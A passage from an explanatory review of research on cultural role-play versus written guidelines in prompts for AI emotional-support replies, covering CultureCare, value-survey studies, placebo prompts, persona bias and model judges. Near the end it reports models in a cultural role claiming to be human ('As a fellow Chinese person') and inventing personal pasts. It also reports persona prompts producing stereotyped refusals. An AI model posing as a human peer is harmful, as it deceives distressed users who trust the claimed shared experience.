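| Strong example for training | 46% | Not rated | 43% | 0.18 |

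The most striking contrast, 80% against 28%, comes from the question on which the psychologists agreed least. Much of their disagreement was between "agree" and "strongly agree", which the 80% figure counts together. When Liu and colleagues merged such categories, agreement on this question rose to 71% and kappa to 0.44, which is still only moderate. The agreement figures for safety also come from just 15 replies that both psychologists rated. Still, a gap of 52 percentage points would probably persist if the ratings were more reliable.

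Liu and colleagues don't break these ratings down by prompt, so the gap doesn't help anyone choose between guidelines and role-play. It also doesn't show that adapting the models helped, because a model with the plain Redditor prompt might have beaten the Reddit users too.

The Reddit replies are also a weak baseline. They average 98 words, and some are very short. When a student in Paris wrote that he missed Jewish company and wished he had a Jewish girlfriend, a Reddit user replied that Paris has plenty of Jews and that he should try to connect with the community. The model made the same suggestion but added several sentences of sympathy. The psychologists found the human replies more authentic and spontaneous, and they warned that the models could miss clinical warning signs because they tend to affirm whatever a person says. Liu and colleagues caution that the comparison is with brief,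 reactive replies and doesn't show that models are better supporters than people in general.

### The guidelines and the marking criteria share their wording

The judge's three cultural criteria repeat three of the seven guidelines in nearly the same words, which should have inflated the guideline prompt's cultural score. Yet guidelines did no better than role-play, whose prompt contained none of the criteria. Role-play may therefore be better at producing cultural content, although its prompt also had the advantage of naming the culture. The judge may also have scored too generously. One model reply to the depressed writer with Chinese parents includes the words "As a fellow Chinese person", which a judge could credit as a sign of cultural knowledge even though the phrase contains no information about China.

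The lead on empathy and helpfulness is more convincing because those criteria come from earlier research on supportive dialogue, not from the guidelines. The guideline prompt does mention advice, which the helpfulness criterion rewards. But none of the seven guidelines mentions empathy or practical steps, so the judge wasn't simply checking whether responses followed them.

The overlap is a bigger problem for the combined prompt, because its lead was largest on the criteria that its guidelines repeat. Human raters also ranked it first for cultural awareness in eight of 12 contests, which gives it some independent support. But their definition of a culturally aware reply repeated the same three ideas, so they weren't fully independent either. A fairer test would have people from each culture write down what they look for in a reply before they see any of the prompts, and score the replies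 on that.

### Can a model judge cultural awareness?

On cultural awareness, Kendall's τ between the judge's and the raters' rankings of the prompts ranged from −0.60, for Llama on German posts, to 1.00, for Qwen on Arabic posts. The 12 values average 0.23, which means the judge and the raters put about six in ten pairs of prompts in the same order, compared with five in ten expected by chance. On emotional support, the average was 0.49, or between seven and eight pairs in ten. Any single value is unreliable, because a random ranking of five prompts reaches 0.6 or higher about 12% of the time.

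Liu and colleagues write that the judge and the raters agreed on the best prompt in most cases, but the published winners and scores match in 12 of 24 contests. That is more than the five or so matches expected from guessing among five prompts, but not a majority. The disagreements can be large. For Qwen on German posts, the raters rated the combined prompt best on emotional support, while the judge ranked it last.

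The guidelines' lead over role-play in emotional support is more reliable than the tie on cultural awareness, because o3-mini's emotional support scores track the raters' moderately well, while its cultural awareness scores barely do. People from these cultures might see a clear difference in cultural awareness between the two prompts that o3-mini missed.

#### One standard for every culture

One possible cause is that a judge applies a single standard everywhere. For *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) recruited 60 people, five from each of 12 countries, to rate short scenes in which an AI system might be misbehaving, for instance by stereotyping someone or encouraging a delusion. Each person answered "yes", "partially" or "no" for 31 scenes, giving 1,860 labels. The scenes tested 11 underlying questions, and the majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of them. Raters in Pakistan,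 the Philippines and Nigeria, for example, were stricter about stereotyping than raters elsewhere.

Four newer models judged the same scenes. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a respectable weighted kappa of 0.633 with the human majorities. But the models' verdicts varied less from country to country than people's did. Ayad and colleagues conclude that judges default to one typical view and understate the differences between cultures. That could explain why o3-mini matched Arabic raters well and German raters badly, if its single standard for a culturally aware reply happened to suit the Arabic posts.

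Two features of the experiment weaken the conclusion. Each country's raters saw scenes adapted to their own country, so some of the differences between countries may come from the scenes. Raters from the same country also often disagreed, so a judge often had no shared national view to match. Agreement within countries averaged 0.28, with 0.54 in Nigeria, 0.20 in Germany and 0.10 in France. The scenes tested for harmful behaviour, and Ayad and colleagues leave empathy for future work.

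One CultureCare result suggests that raters from the same culture shared a sense of what a culturally aware reply looks like, at least when comparing models. In a separate test, three raters per culture chose the best of the three small models, all using the combined prompt. All three raters picked different models in only 5% of cases for cultural awareness and 13% for emotional support, compared with the 22% expected from random choices. This makes it harder to blame the judge's poor match with the raters on disagreements among them.

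#### What judges overlook

Judges also miss errors that a local reader would notice. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped mark 7,470 cultural and linguistic errors in long replies by language models. For example, one story set in Bangladesh put a character in a coffee shop where a local would expect a roadside tea stall. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that drops when a judge misses errors or flags correct text. No judge found more than 48% of the errors people had found.

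The judges were worst at noticing when a reply left out essential cultural context. The six best found only 19% to 31% of those omissions. Omission is the mistake to expect from a guideline prompt that never names the culture, while role-play seems more likely to produce confident generalizations, which a judge can see in the text. Missed omissions would therefore make the guidelines look better than they are in the CultureCare results. Giving one judge definitions and examples of each type of error raised the share of subtle errors it found by only about seven percentage points.

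Language is another source of error. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six judges assessed the same replies in English and five other languages. Verdicts on cultural sensitivity changed less predictably after translation than verdicts on the other five criteria. On requests for advice in areas such as finance, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching verdicts across languages 89% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement was only 0.19 because it gave nearly every reply the same verdict. The study didn't test German, but most German posts in CultureCare are in German and most of the others are in English, so some of the judge's trouble with the German replies could come from the language rather than the culture.

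#### Where judges do well

Other tests of model judges are more encouraging. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two model judges agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time on whether a reply followed a documented cultural norm. In *CURE* (2025), the judge's scores for 400 replies to questions about culture correlated with trained annotators' scores at 0.72 to 0.81.

The difference seems to depend on what the judge has to decide. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a test in which the same five judges and three people rated the same answers to cultural questions. On how well an answer did its task, the judges agreed with people 88% as closely as people agreed with each other. On two more subjective criteria, the figure fell to 58% and 66%. O3-mini's task was closer to these subjective criteria, because it had no documented norm to check against and had to use its own knowledge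 to decide whether a reply showed an understanding of the writer's culture.

Success with one community doesn't carry over to another, either. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), five judges scored AI-generated stories for five African communities. Their scores for Luo stories correlated with those of Luo raters at 0.82 to 0.89. But they scored Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than that community's raters did, although those raters also agreed poorly among themselves.

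*Jury Duty* (2026) tested judges that assess images as well as text, and found that how well a judge matched human raters still depended on the raters' culture, even when the judge was told to play a member of that culture.

Response length may also distort the scores. In CURE, about a quarter of the serious disagreements between judge and annotators arose because one side mistook length for coherence. Liu and colleagues note that the combined prompt produced especially long and structured replies, but don't give lengths for each prompt. Some of the combined prompt's lead on cultural awareness could come from longer replies having more room to mention culture.

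### Single replies from 2024 models

All five models date from 2024, and the differences between small and large models show no consistent trend to extend to current systems. Role-play's cultural lead over guidelines fell from 0.12 in Llama 8B to 0.01 in Llama 70B. In Qwen, guidelines led by 0.04 at 7B, but role-play led by 0.10 at 72B. The emotional benefit of guidelines over the plain prompt shrank with size in Llama and grew in Qwen.

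Larger model size raised cultural awareness even without cultural instructions. Llama 70B with the plain prompt scored 3.54, about the same as Llama 8B with guidelines (3.49) or role-play (3.61). If this trend continued, stronger models would need less prompting to notice a writer's culture, and the choice between the two prompts would matter less. But Aya, a multilingual model with only 8 billion parameters, had a higher overall score with the combined prompt (4.51) than either large model had with any prompt.

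Each model also wrote just one reply per post. Guidelines might be more useful in a longer exchange, where the model can adjust as the person shares more, while a cultural role might become harder to keep up once the person asks where the model grew up. The CultureCare results can't confirm or rule out either possibility. The raters from the four cultures also never saw replies from the two larger models, so everything known about how the prompts performed on those models depends on o3-mini.

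## Role-play on value surveys: answering as someone from a named country

Cultural role-play did not change emotional support in CultureCare, but Liu and colleagues had taken the method from survey research, where it has worked much better. GPT-4o's answers were eleven times closer to Jordanians' real survey answers when it was prompted to answer as an average person from Jordan.

### A map of the world's values

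The Jordan result comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). Tao, Viberg and colleagues later extended the paper to newer models and published it in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. The 2024 version tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), on ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine two large international surveys and had usable data for 107 countries and territories. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality, abortion, the aims a country should put first, and the qualities children should learn at home.

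Each model answered under two kinds of prompt. The plain one began, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The cultural one added that this human being was born in, and living in, a named country. The model could reply only with a number, a letter or a short choice from a list. Because small changes in wording can shift a model's answers, the researchers repeated the test with ten versions of the role, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", and averaged the results. (GPT-3 went out of service before they could try more than one.)

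To compare ten answers at once, Tao and colleagues turned them into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard chart of cultural values. The calculation has four steps:

1. Put every respondent's answers on a common scale, so that a ten-point question doesn't outweigh a three-point one.
2. Use principal component analysis, a method for summarising many answers in a few scores, to get two scores per person. One runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance and gender equality), the other from traditional to secular values.
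3. Average the scores of a country's respondents to get the country's point on the map.
4. Apply the same weights to the model's answers and measure the straight line between the two points:

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

A model that was off by 3 units on one score and 4 on the other would be at a distance of 5 from the country. The map's two scores account for only 39% of the variation in the survey answers.

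When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of people in Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands. Jordan was the furthest of the 107 countries, at a distance of 4.10. When the prompt told GPT-4o to answer as someone from Jordan, that distance fell by 91%, to 0.36.

For Finland, by contrast, the prompt made GPT-4o less accurate. Its default answers, given as a typical human being, were only 0.20 from those of real Finns, but its answers as a Finn were 2.43 away. The prompt must therefore have moved the answers by at least 2.23 units. The same happened for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland. Taiwan's result is harder to excuse, because the default answers were already 2.40 away and the prompt increased the distance to 3.94.

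| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries that moved closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

With role-play, GPT-4o's answers moved closer to those of 76 countries but not to those of the other 31. The last column counts any improvement, however small, so GPT-3 can have one of the best shares despite the smallest average gain. The average distances are more informative, and they show that role-play became much more effective with GPT-4. Even so, the remaining average distance of 1.57 is about the same as the distance between GPT-4o's default answers and Uruguay's.

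### Seven considerations added to a persona

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) based their roles on individual respondents to the World Values Survey in Egypt and the United States, rather than on an average citizen of each country. They matched each Egyptian with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, which gave 303 personas per country. One prompt casts the model as a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum, Egypt, who has higher education and considers himself lower middle class. The model must then answer a survey question so that readers would believe this man chose the answer.

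The researchers used 30 questions and scored the answers in two ways. The hard score is the share of answers that exactly match those of the real respondent. The soft score gives partial credit on ordered scales:

soft score = 1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1)

On a five-point scale, an answer one step off earned 0.75. Questions on which the matched Egyptian and American agreed were dropped, so a model couldn't do well by giving answers common to both countries.

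GPT-3.5's average soft score was 0.65 for the American respondents and 0.49 for the Egyptian respondents. Across all four models tested, the simulated answers matched men's answers better than women's, and the match improved with education and social class. A detailed persona specifies whom to imitate, but the model may still have learned much less about a working-class woman in Aswan than about a professional in Cairo.

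To improve the Egyptian results, AlKhamissi and colleagues devised anthropological prompting, which puts seven written considerations before the persona. In shortened form, they are:

1. Insiders and outsiders think about a question differently.
2. Where people live, what language they speak and who their relatives are all matter.
3. Personal values and experience shape how people see daily life.
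4. Income and class affect answers.
5. No culture is better than another.
6. Age and place matter.
7. People respond to the exact phrasing of a question.

This pairs role-play with written guidance, much as CultureCare's combined prompt does, but for a different purpose. The considerations are meant to help the model predict what a particular Egyptian would say, and none concerns how to treat him.

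| GPT-3.5 answering as Egyptians, in English | Soft score | Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Persona alone | 0.483 | 0.244 |
| Persona with seven considerations | 0.510 | 0.284 |

The addition produced about four more exact matches per 100 answers, even though the longer prompt got one attempt at each question and the persona alone got five, with the answer decided by majority vote. It also made the results more even across social classes and levels of education.

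The considerations may not account for all of the gain, because the longer prompt also told the model to write a paragraph of reasoning before choosing an answer, while the persona prompt forbade any commentary. The researchers didn't test the persona with reasoning but no considerations, which would have separated the two effects. Asking the questions in Arabic instead of English, with no considerations, helped about as much as the seven considerations and the reasoning together. In the main experiment, this change raised GPT-3.5's soft score on the Egyptians from 0.471 to 0.502 and its hard score from 0.234 to 0.286.

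Researchers still use anthropological prompting as a point of comparison. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) uses a version that instructs the model to consider personal experience but gives no detail about the person except their nationality.

### GPT-5 as a national chatbot

In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 with and without role-play, which served as a baseline for their main interest, a method for generating training data. The prompt told the model that it was a chatbot of a given country, knew the country's culture very well, and should answer from that knowledge. This role is looser than Tao's average person. The instruction to use cultural knowledge also resembles CultureCare's fourth guideline, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a role.

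| Test | What earns a high score | All cultures, plain → role-play | China, plain → role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, easy | Picking the right fact from four options | 89% → 90% | 83% → 85% |
| CulturalBench, hard | Judging all four options correctly | 60% → 60% | 59% → 63% |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Picking the country's most common opinion | 46% → 60% | 40% → 57% |
| World Values Survey | Answers close to the country's (0–100) | 62 → 70 | 59 → 68 |
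| Prism | A culturally aware reply to an open question (1–5) | 2.2 → 4.5 | 1.9 → 4.3 |

Role-play had little effect on factual knowledge. Scores on the hard version rose for seven cultures, fell for four and stayed the same for four. This is expected, since telling a model to answer as a Nigerian doesn't give it new facts.

Role-play brought GPT-5's answers much closer to people's opinions for all 14 cultures in GlobalOpinionQA and all eight in the World Values Survey test. Even Germany, Britain and the United States, whose opinions GPT-5 already matched best without role-play, saw improvement. Tao and colleagues had found that role-play made GPT-4o's answers less accurate for Finland and Switzerland. The GPT-5 results suggest that this problem may have become less common, although they didn't cover either country. Role-play also made GPT-5's accuracy more even across cultures. Without it,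 GPT-5 picked the majority opinion 15 percentage points more often for the United States than for China, and role-play cut that gap to seven points.

The most dramatic result is on Prism, a collection of real conversations between language models and people from 75 countries. Yao and colleagues kept 468 questions on which cultures tend to differ and had a model judge rate the replies from 1 to 5. In one place they say Gemini 2.5 Pro rated response quality, and in another they say GPT-4o rated culture-awareness. The meaning of the scores is clearer from the scale they gave human annotators, where a reply gets a 1 if it conflicts with the culture, a 2 if it is neutral and would work anywhere, and a 5 only if it gives a detailed and accurate picture of the culture that would satisfy an insider.

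If the model judge used a similar scale, China's 1.9 is roughly the score for a competent reply with nothing Chinese in it. Nobody had told plain GPT-5 which country the reply was for, so nothing prompted it to include Chinese content. Its scores for the other 13 cultures were also low, between 1.9 and 2.9. The rise to 4.3 shows that GPT-5 can produce plenty of Chinese cultural content and does so when a prompt names the country, but not that this would have better served the people who asked the questions. The main comparison by annotators from the cultures concerned used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, so it doesn't establish whether this is true for GPT-5.

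### Closer, but in which direction?

Distance is a flawed measure of a prompt's success because it doesn't show whether the model moved in the right direction. Suppose a country lies four units east of a model's default answers. A prompt that moves the model two units east and three units north reduces the distance to 3.6, although most of that movement has nothing to do with how the country differs. A prompt that moves the model nine units due east has exactly the right direction but overshoots, leaving the model 5 units away.

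*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, measured both distance and direction for eight models and eight countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Naming a country often moved a model's answers closer to that country's position, but the effect varied widely between countries and between models, and answers that ended up closer had not always moved in the right direction. The models' default answers also covered a much smaller part of the map than the eight countries did. The thesis also tested giving the model a person's name instead of their country, which changed the answers less reliably. A service that wants its model to adapt to a user's culture would do better to find out where the user is from than to rely on their name.

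A shorter distance can also hide a loss of variety. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected a dataset called Re³Culture from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Jing Yao led both this study and *CAReDiO*. The participants filled in two value questionnaires and answered open questions about concrete situations, such as how to turn down a blind date arranged by older relatives. The researchers compared these answers with those of models given no role, a cultural role, or a role with demographic details.

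Both kinds of role brought the models' answers closer to those of the real participants, on both the questionnaires and the open questions. But a random sample of real people from the same culture still represented the whole group considerably better. The simulated people also differed less from one another than real people did, even when the prompts varied their demographic details. They resembled adults under 45 more than older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

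Yao and colleagues also asked the participants to answer twice, once for themselves and once for what they believed their community expects. In nearly all the cultures, the role-playing models' answers were closer to the second set. A model in a cultural role therefore tends to give the answers people assume everyone around them would give. This is worrying for someone whose distress comes from falling short of those expectations, as it does for many CultureCare writers.

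### From a country's average to one person's problem

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversation. In Re³Culture, Yao and colleagues found that even real people's survey answers are a poor guide to which values they will put first in a given situation. Participants completed a questionnaire measuring ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction, and later ranked the values that mattered to them in particular situations. Their questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher about 53% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A language model had sorted the values from the situations into the ten categories, and its mistakes could have lowered the figure somewhat.

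Priorities also changed with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but gave self-direction much more weight on personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). A model that perfectly reproduced a young woman's questionnaire answers would still lack information about how she weighs her parents' wishes against her own when she wants to leave home. Matching only her country's average would provide even less information about her, since people of different ages, regions and ethnic groups within a culture differed almost as much as whole cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on the same questionnaire).

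Values are also a small part of what people look for in a reply. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons Prism participants gave for preferring one reply over another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Participants mentioned helpfulness in 56% of their explanations, factual accuracy in 30%, and agreement with their own values in only 11%. Some people may care about values without saying so, but a model could still match a country's opinions perfectly and neglect most of what these users said they wanted.

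In Tao's prompt, the model answers as an average person born in a country and living there. That description excludes many people who might need a culturally sensitive reply, including most of CultureCare's Chinese writers. For example, no national average describes a student in Melbourne whose parents grew up in Fuzhou, and the student may be writing because two sets of expectations clash.

*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged depression less severe, and were less likely to recommend a therapist to a friend, when asked in Chinese rather than English. Earlier research had found a similar pattern in people. Prompts like Tao's also shifted the models toward Chinese attitudes, though the effect seemed to depend on the model. The CultureCare writer whose parents insist that depression doesn't exist already hears that view at home,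 and would hear it again from a model that imitated it well.

Yao and colleagues print two replies to the question "Is it okay to cut family off?" that show a reply can score high on culture without giving good advice. The first, from an unadapted Llama model, calls it a difficult decision, says that boundaries may be necessary in cases of abuse, and suggests talking to friends or a therapist. The second, from a version trained on their Chinese cultural data, says that filial piety and harmony are foundational, allows for temporary separation in extreme cases, and says the family is expected to repair the relationship. On the annotators' scale, the first reply would probably get a 2 for being generic and the second would score higher, even though the first would be safer for someone with a violent father.

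## Tests of what cultural role-play changes: noise, bias and false identity

When a prompt names a country, a model's answers may change without the model having adapted to that country, because language models also react to wording that has nothing to do with culture. In *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the apparent adaptation might come from this general sensitivity to wording.

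### A placebo for prompts

Mukherjee and colleagues compared prompts containing cultural cues, such as a country, with prompts containing cues that shouldn't affect a cultural judgement, such as a house number. The second kind served as a placebo, because a model's answers can change for reasons other than culture, just as patients in a drug trial can improve for reasons other than the drug.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions about Moroccan etiquette and gets 30 right. When the prompt tells it to answer as someone from Morocco, it gets 36 right, an apparent gain of six. Then the prompt tells it to answer as someone who lives at house number 44, and it gets 35 right. The part of the gain that comes from naming Morocco is

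score with country − score with placebo = 36 − 35 = 1

The other five correct answers came from something the two prompts share, perhaps just the instruction to answer as a particular person.

The experiment used four kinds of cultural cue (country, personal name, favourite food and a word for a relative) and five kinds of placebo (disease, hobby, favourite programming language, favourite planet and house number). Each kind had 30 examples, each in five wordings. The researchers paired every version with 50 questions from each of four datasets, which gave 270,000 answers per model. Two datasets were culturally sensitive: EtiCor, on regional etiquette, and CALI, on inferences that Americans and Indians may draw differently. The other two were meant to be neutral: science and economics questions from MMLU, and everyday moral judgements from ETHICS.

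A model that handles the cues sensibly should vary its answers most when a prompt combines a cultural cue with a culturally sensitive question. Of the four models, only GPT-4 roughly did so. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied about as much with the placebos as with the cultural cues, and they varied on the neutral datasets too. On the 50 MMLU questions, some cues changed as many as 15 of Llama's answers. "India" changed seven and "biryani" changed 14, although both point to the same country.

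One ETHICS item describes someone who admired a neighbour's prized roses and picked them. When Llama had to answer as a learner of Groovy, a programming language, it judged the sentence's grammar and called it acceptable, but as a learner of Java, it judged the act and called it unacceptable. Cultural cues could also distort answers to factual questions. When asked which regions most recent migrants to the United States had come from, Llama and Mistral based their answers on the culture in the prompt, although the correct answer does not depend on it.

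The experiment mainly measured how much answers varied from cue to cue, so it counted a correct adjustment to Moroccan etiquette the same way as a random change. Some cultural cues were also faulty. For example, the word for a relative meant to represent Japan was *qi*, which is Chinese for "wife". The results therefore don't invalidate the survey gains from role-play, which researchers measured against real people's answers. But they do show that those survey studies should have included a placebo role. Random answers tend toward the middle of a scale, which could accidentally bring a model with unusually liberal default answers closer to the answers people give in many countries.

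Guideline prompts need the same control, because adding any paragraph to a prompt may change the reply. A direct placebo would keep the wording of the seven CultureCare guidelines but replace culture with an irrelevant topic, as in "Value and respect differences between programming languages." Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the guidelines' advantage in emotional support came from their cultural content.

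### Traits that shouldn't matter

GPT-4's better result suggests that stronger models react less to arbitrary words, but they may still react to a role in ways its designer didn't intend. *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 34 personas, including a man, a woman, a doctor, a cleaner, a thin person and a fat person. The models judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable in a particular country or region. In one story, Sarah eats with her left hand at a friend's home in India. Llama 3.1 correctly judged this unacceptable when given the persona of a woman, but acceptable when given that of a man.

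The stories came from NORMAD, which covers 75 countries. The first row below gives each model's accuracy without a persona, and the others give the change in percentage points, averaged over three wordings of the persona prompt.

| Persona | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 57.50% | 16.52% | 58.03% |
| Man | −3.28 | −3.68 | +9.09 | −1.45 |
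| Woman | +0.94 | +0.63 | +22.71 | −1.34 |
| Thin person | −0.19 | +0.32 | +8.62 | −0.24 |
| Fat person | −0.90 | −3.44 | +13.02 | −3.40 |
| Able-bodied person | +0.05 | −2.13 | +18.75 | −1.73 |
| Physically disabled person | −1.59 | −3.81 | +22.97 | −7.33 |
| Well-travelled person | +0.59 | +2.49 | +13.85 | +0.22 |

GPT-4o-mini was less accurate when playing a fat or disabled person, although neither trait makes someone worse at judging table manners. Some refusals contained explicit stereotypes. Llama wrote, "As a man, I may not possess the same nuanced understanding of emotions". GPT-4o-mini, playing a disabled person, refused on the grounds that it might not understand social norms as well as someone without disabilities.

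Mistral's large gains probably have little to do with culture. Each story had three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%, and Mistral scored half that without a persona. On EtiCor, where the answers were only yes or no, it scored 12%. Mistral may often have failed to give a usable answer, and the persona prompts may have helped it follow the format.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also tried a persona that was simply "a human", and its results were very close to those without any persona. This rough placebo suggests that the differences between personas come mostly from the traits in the prompt, not from the instruction to play someone.

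Some differences are harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by about seven points when it played a transgender man or woman, and it did poorly in these roles on norms in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Iran. The researchers suggest that this may reflect how unwelcoming those countries are to transgender people, rather than a bias about the persona's abilities. But the model was asked whether people in the country would accept the behaviour in the story, which doesn't depend on whether they would accept the person answering.

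The study gave none of its 34 personas a nationality and didn't test written guidelines, so it can't show whether guidelines work better than a cultural role. But it gives developers a reason to be careful about adding detail to a cultural role. Adding a sex, a body type or a level of education to "a person from Egypt" may change the model's judgement of Egyptian norms through stereotypes about the added trait. A guideline prompt with no role avoids this risk.

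### Advice from a "native speaker"

A role can also change what a model advises someone to do. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum. The models answered them in two ways for each of 12 languages. With a persona prompt, the model read the English question and replied in English as a native speaker of, say, Korean. With native-language generation, both the question and the reply were in Korean, and the researchers had the reply translated into English.

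One question was about a boyfriend who responds to all feedback with "I didn't mean to." GPT-5.5's reply in Korean included the line "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When role-playing a native Korean speaker writing in English, it suggested telling the boyfriend that if he keeps making feedback about his intentions, "we're not solving anything".

Won and Hu also had the models choose one of three courses of action for each question. Confrontation means raising the problem directly with the other person or an authority. Disengagement means pausing or avoiding contact. Redirection covers options such as compromise, mediation or a different way of communicating.

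| | Confrontation | Disengagement | Redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question, no persona | 34.1% | 13.9% | 52.0% |
| Native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 14.3% | 53.4% |
| Native-language generation | 28.8% | 13.5% | 57.6% |

The persona reduced confrontation by 1.8 percentage points, about a third of the reduction from using the language itself. Languages that led to more confrontational choices when the model wrote in them often did so with the persona too. The persona therefore seems to reproduce some of the differences between languages, but the advice stays closer to what the model would have given an English speaker.

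The differences in the open-ended replies matter more for emotional support. With the persona, the replies contained more positive language and more words about togetherness, but a model judge rated them less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. They also gave less help with planning what to do and thinking through the consequences, especially on questions about friends and work.

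These effects don't seem to be reactions to arbitrary wording. Won and Hu tried two other wordings of the persona on 100 questions, and both again produced more confrontation and less practical guidance than native-language generation. With Claude Sonnet 5 as a second judge, 12 of the 13 average differences in style and guidance had the same direction. The main differences also remained when the researchers kept only the questions whose meaning was best preserved in translation.

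However, no Korean speakers judged whether the Korean replies were better. Won and Hu say their results describe models, not language communities, and a softer reply isn't necessarily more Korean. The questions also came from an English-language forum, so the problems may reflect Western assumptions whatever language the model uses. The study shows that a persona is a poor substitute for native-language generation if a developer wants the same advice, but not which advice people would prefer. It didn't test written guidelines.

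### Getting a familiar culture backwards

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, did have human answers to compare with, from an earlier study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Some were "engaging" emotions that tie people together, such as friendly feelings and guilt, and others were "disengaging" emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. Overall, Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse.

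Six models answered the same questions as people from the United States, Mexico and Chile, 190 times each. All six got the European American pattern backwards by having Americans express engaging emotions more strongly, even though Americans are probably the people best represented in their training data. Three of the models also made European Americans more expressive overall than Latin Americans, the opposite of the human result. When the models had to choose between pairs of emotions instead of rating each one, most got overall expressiveness right, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected the American pattern.

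Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest the error may come from training that rewards models for being pleasant. If so, assigning a role doesn't remove the model's habitual friendliness. In a support service, that friendliness could be harmless or even welcome, but they warn that it may seem intrusive to people who expect more reserve.

The models' answers were also too uniform. To measure this, the researchers calculated the effective number of ratings in use:

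N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that gave rating i. N is 2 if a model gives only 5s and 6s, equally often, and 6 if it uses all six ratings equally. For the United States, N averaged 4.94 for people and 2.79 for models. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, increased variety in only two of the six models and didn't reliably bring the answers closer to people's. A model playing an American therefore tends to give much the same answers each time, and on this measure they don't match those of real Americans.

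Surprisingly, all six models came closer to the human results for Mexico and Chile when the prompts were in English rather than Spanish, the language of the human study. AlKhamissi and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-3.5, which matched Egyptians better in Arabic. These conflicting results are another reason not to assume that the Korean replies in Won and Hu's experiment are more authentic. Like that experiment, the emotion study tested only roles. It also asked models how they would express their own emotions, and a model could get this wrong but still respond well to someone else's.

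### "As a fellow Chinese person"

A cultural role can also lead the model to claim a false identity, even when its advice is good. In CultureCare, the reply to the writer whose parents deny that depression exists says, "As a fellow Chinese person, I know depression isn't always understood in our culture". The model isn't Chinese and never had parents who dismissed its feelings. Liu and colleagues say the model was adapted with guidelines and marked signals. The only prompt they tested that contains both also assigns the cultural role, so the role was probably part of the prompt for this reply.

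CultureCare's prompts include an instruction not to mention the role, probably to stop replies from opening with phrases such as "As an English-speaking Redditor from Chinese culture". But a model that follows this instruction while playing a Chinese person can hardly avoid presenting the identity as real.

The models were also imitating a forum where people often talk about themselves. Self-disclosure was one of the more common kinds of support in the human replies to Arabic and Chinese posts. When the 20-year-old with strict parents wrote about his depression, a 15-year-old replied that his own parents demanded nothing less than the best. Such a reply is comforting partly because it's evidence that someone else is living through the same thing, and that evidence would be false if a model wrote the reply.

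Aya's replies contained more self-disclosure with the combined prompt than with role-play alone, perhaps because the extra material gave the model more to build a personal story from. The difference was small, another language model classified the replies, and Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis for the other models. Still, the result suggests that adding guidelines to a role doesn't stop a model from inventing a past, at least when none of the guidelines forbids it.

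The two psychologists who rated CultureCare replies noted that users need to know when they are interacting with an AI, and asked whether a model should closely mimic a human or keep a distinct voice. The risk of a false identity grows in a longer conversation, where the model would have to invent more of its past or admit that it had misled someone who trusted it.

#### What the developers' rules require

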